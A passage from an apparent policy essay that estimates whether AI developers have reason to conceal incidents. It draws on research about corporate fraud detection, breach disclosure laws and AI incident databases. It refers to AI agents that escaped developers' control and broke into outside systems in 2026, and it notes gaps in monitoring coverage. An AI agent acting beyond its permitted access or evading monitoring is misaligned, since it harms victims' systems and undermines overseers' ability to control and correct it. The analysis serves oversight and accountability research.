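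Companies hold back ordinary financial news too. Kothari, Shu and Wysocki (2009), in *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?*, reasoned that if managers leak good news early and save up bad news, each bad announcement should move the share price more than each good one. They found this pattern and concluded that managers delay bad news on average. The announcements they studied included dividend cuts and revised forecasts, according to *The Effect of News*, a review of the paper. But investors may react more strongly to bad news anyway, which would produce a similar result. A company also cannot hide a dividend cut for good, so these findings concern delay and offer little evidence about failures that might never come out.

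All these studies miss failures that nobody ever discovered. The 47 withheld attacks are the ones that outsiders found. Public companies disclosed about 300 attacks in those six years, while a Verizon report counted more than 20,000 breaches across the US private sector. Many of those breaches were at private companies with no duty to investors, so the gap does not measure concealment. The attacks that remain hidden may also be milder than the ones outsiders found, since a large theft leaves more traces.

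*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen to estimate how much fraud normally stays hidden. Andersen audited about a fifth of large US public companies in 2001, when its client Enron failed in an accounting scandal. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, and journalists and investors searched their accounts for similar fraud. The paper compares how often these companies and others were found to have committed fraud that began before the scandal.

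If Andersen's former clients and other companies were equally likely to commit fraud, the extra frauds found at Andersen's former clients show how much normal scrutiny misses. For example, if fraud came to light at 3% of Andersen's former clients and 1% of other companies, normal scrutiny would catch at most a third of frauds, because even the intense search of Andersen's former clients probably missed some. The actual estimates of the share caught ranged from 29% to 52% depending on the type of misconduct, with a best estimate of 33%. The researchers also estimated that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year, though they counted alleged frauds that had ended in settlements, without proof of intent.

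If a company has a 33% chance of being caught, deterring it from hiding bad news takes a penalty of about twice the cost of disclosure. The 33% figure is a useful starting point, but it describes financial fraud, which differs from a hidden safety failure. Auditors examine a public company's accounts every year, while nobody had a comparable duty to examine AI developers' records of their agents before 2026.

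### Whether reporting laws change behaviour

Newer work suggests that mandatory deadlines make companies disclose sooner. Bell (2026), in *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosures and Capital Markets*, found that companies disclosed breaches far more quickly after discovery once the SEC's four-business-day rule took effect. Their first filings were shorter and less specific than before, but more likely to discuss materiality and to be updated later. Because the study looks at disclosed breaches, it can't show how many companies decided they had nothing to file.

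State breach notification laws may also have made sudden crashes in share prices more likely. States adopted the laws at different times, which let Obaydin, Xu and Zurbruegg (2024) look for changes after each one passed. In *The unintended cost of data breach notification laws*, they found that crash risk rose, and suggest that managers who had to disclose breaches held back other bad news to avoid alarming investors. Crashes are only an indirect sign of hidden news, but a law that covers one kind of failure could give companies more reason to hide another.

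The cost of disclosure also seems to depend on a company's size. Block studied 54 filings under the SEC's rule. Shares in companies worth less than $2 billion fell 7.49% on average between the day before the filing and five trading days after it, while shares in larger companies rose 0.43%. The sample is small, and Block did not adjust for movements in the wider market. But the result is a reason to doubt that fear of investors alone would stop a very large AI developer from disclosing a modest incident.

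### The evidence on AI incidents

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the SEC filings of the companies that provided or used the systems. The companies reported only 33 of the incidents (1.7%) in their filings. For half of the incidents, the company mentioned that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing.

Companies had disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of technical failures, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute this gap to the SEC's focus on investors, since harm to the public often costs the company nothing. The share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

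These figures do not show that companies concealed the other 98% of incidents. Most were probably too small to matter to investors, and companies may have announced some of them elsewhere. The study also leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, which the researchers linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. The databases it uses depend largely on press coverage, so an incident known only inside a laboratory would not appear.

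AI incident databases can miss even incidents that regulators have made public. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (2025) found 20 trading errors by AI-driven systems on financial regulators' websites, none of which appeared in any of four leading AI incident databases.

*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) uses "dark figure", a criminology term for crimes missing from official records, to describe AI incidents that remain unknown. The paper points out that a developer controls the record of what its agents did, how it labels an incident and when it publishes. OpenAI's monitoring covered only 20% of samples in the training runs behind two of its reported cases. Neither Lemieux and Abouzeid nor Allmendinger and colleagues model a developer's decision to report, so any estimate of p, D or S for an AI laboratory has to rely partly on comparisons with other industries.

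### How an AI laboratory differs

The chance of discovery, p, is probably lower for an incident that stays inside the laboratory than for a typical data breach, because no customer notices stolen money and no hacker threatens to publish the data. The evidence may be a few lines in enormous logs that only the developer can search. Staff who understand it may fear for their jobs if they talk.

That changes once an agent reaches someone else's systems. The victim may have its own logs, and outsiders can search public websites for traces. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that the research group Transluce used such traces to move the earliest known activity by these agents from May 2026 back to March. Developers also keep detailed records that a later investigator could read, and outside assessors now work inside some developers. For these incidents p could be higher than for an ordinary breach, though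 a victim can still fail to notice for months, as happened with the Medicare portal.

The cost of disclosure, D, could be unusually high. A developer that admits it lost control of its agents may face pressure to stop training or delay a release while its rivals continue. It may also lose customers who bought its models to work unsupervised, and strengthen the case for regulation. But a developer that would pause training anyway does not avoid the cost of a pause by staying silent. An internal incident usually injures no one who could sue, whereas lawsuits follow almost every disclosed data breach. Some customers may even trust a developer more for reporting a problem before anyone was hurt. On balance, D seems higher than for a data breach when the incident casts doubt on a major model, and lower when the developer can fix a narrow fault and carry on.

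Delaying disclosure is also more valuable in an industry that releases new models every few months. A short delay can give a developer time to finish a launch or a funding round, and by then it can describe the fault as a problem with an old model.

The legal part of S is small, since the new state laws cap fines at a few million dollars and do not cover many incidents. The rest of S could be much larger, as it was for Cruise when it lost its permits. AI developers generally do not need a permit to operate, so regulators have less power to impose a similar loss on them. But they depend on governments, large customers and their own researchers, many of whom chose a developer partly because it promised to be careful. A listed developer could also face shareholder lawsuits over misleading statements. The break-ins of 2026 have led to investigations but no known fines, so developers still have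 little experience to help them estimate S.
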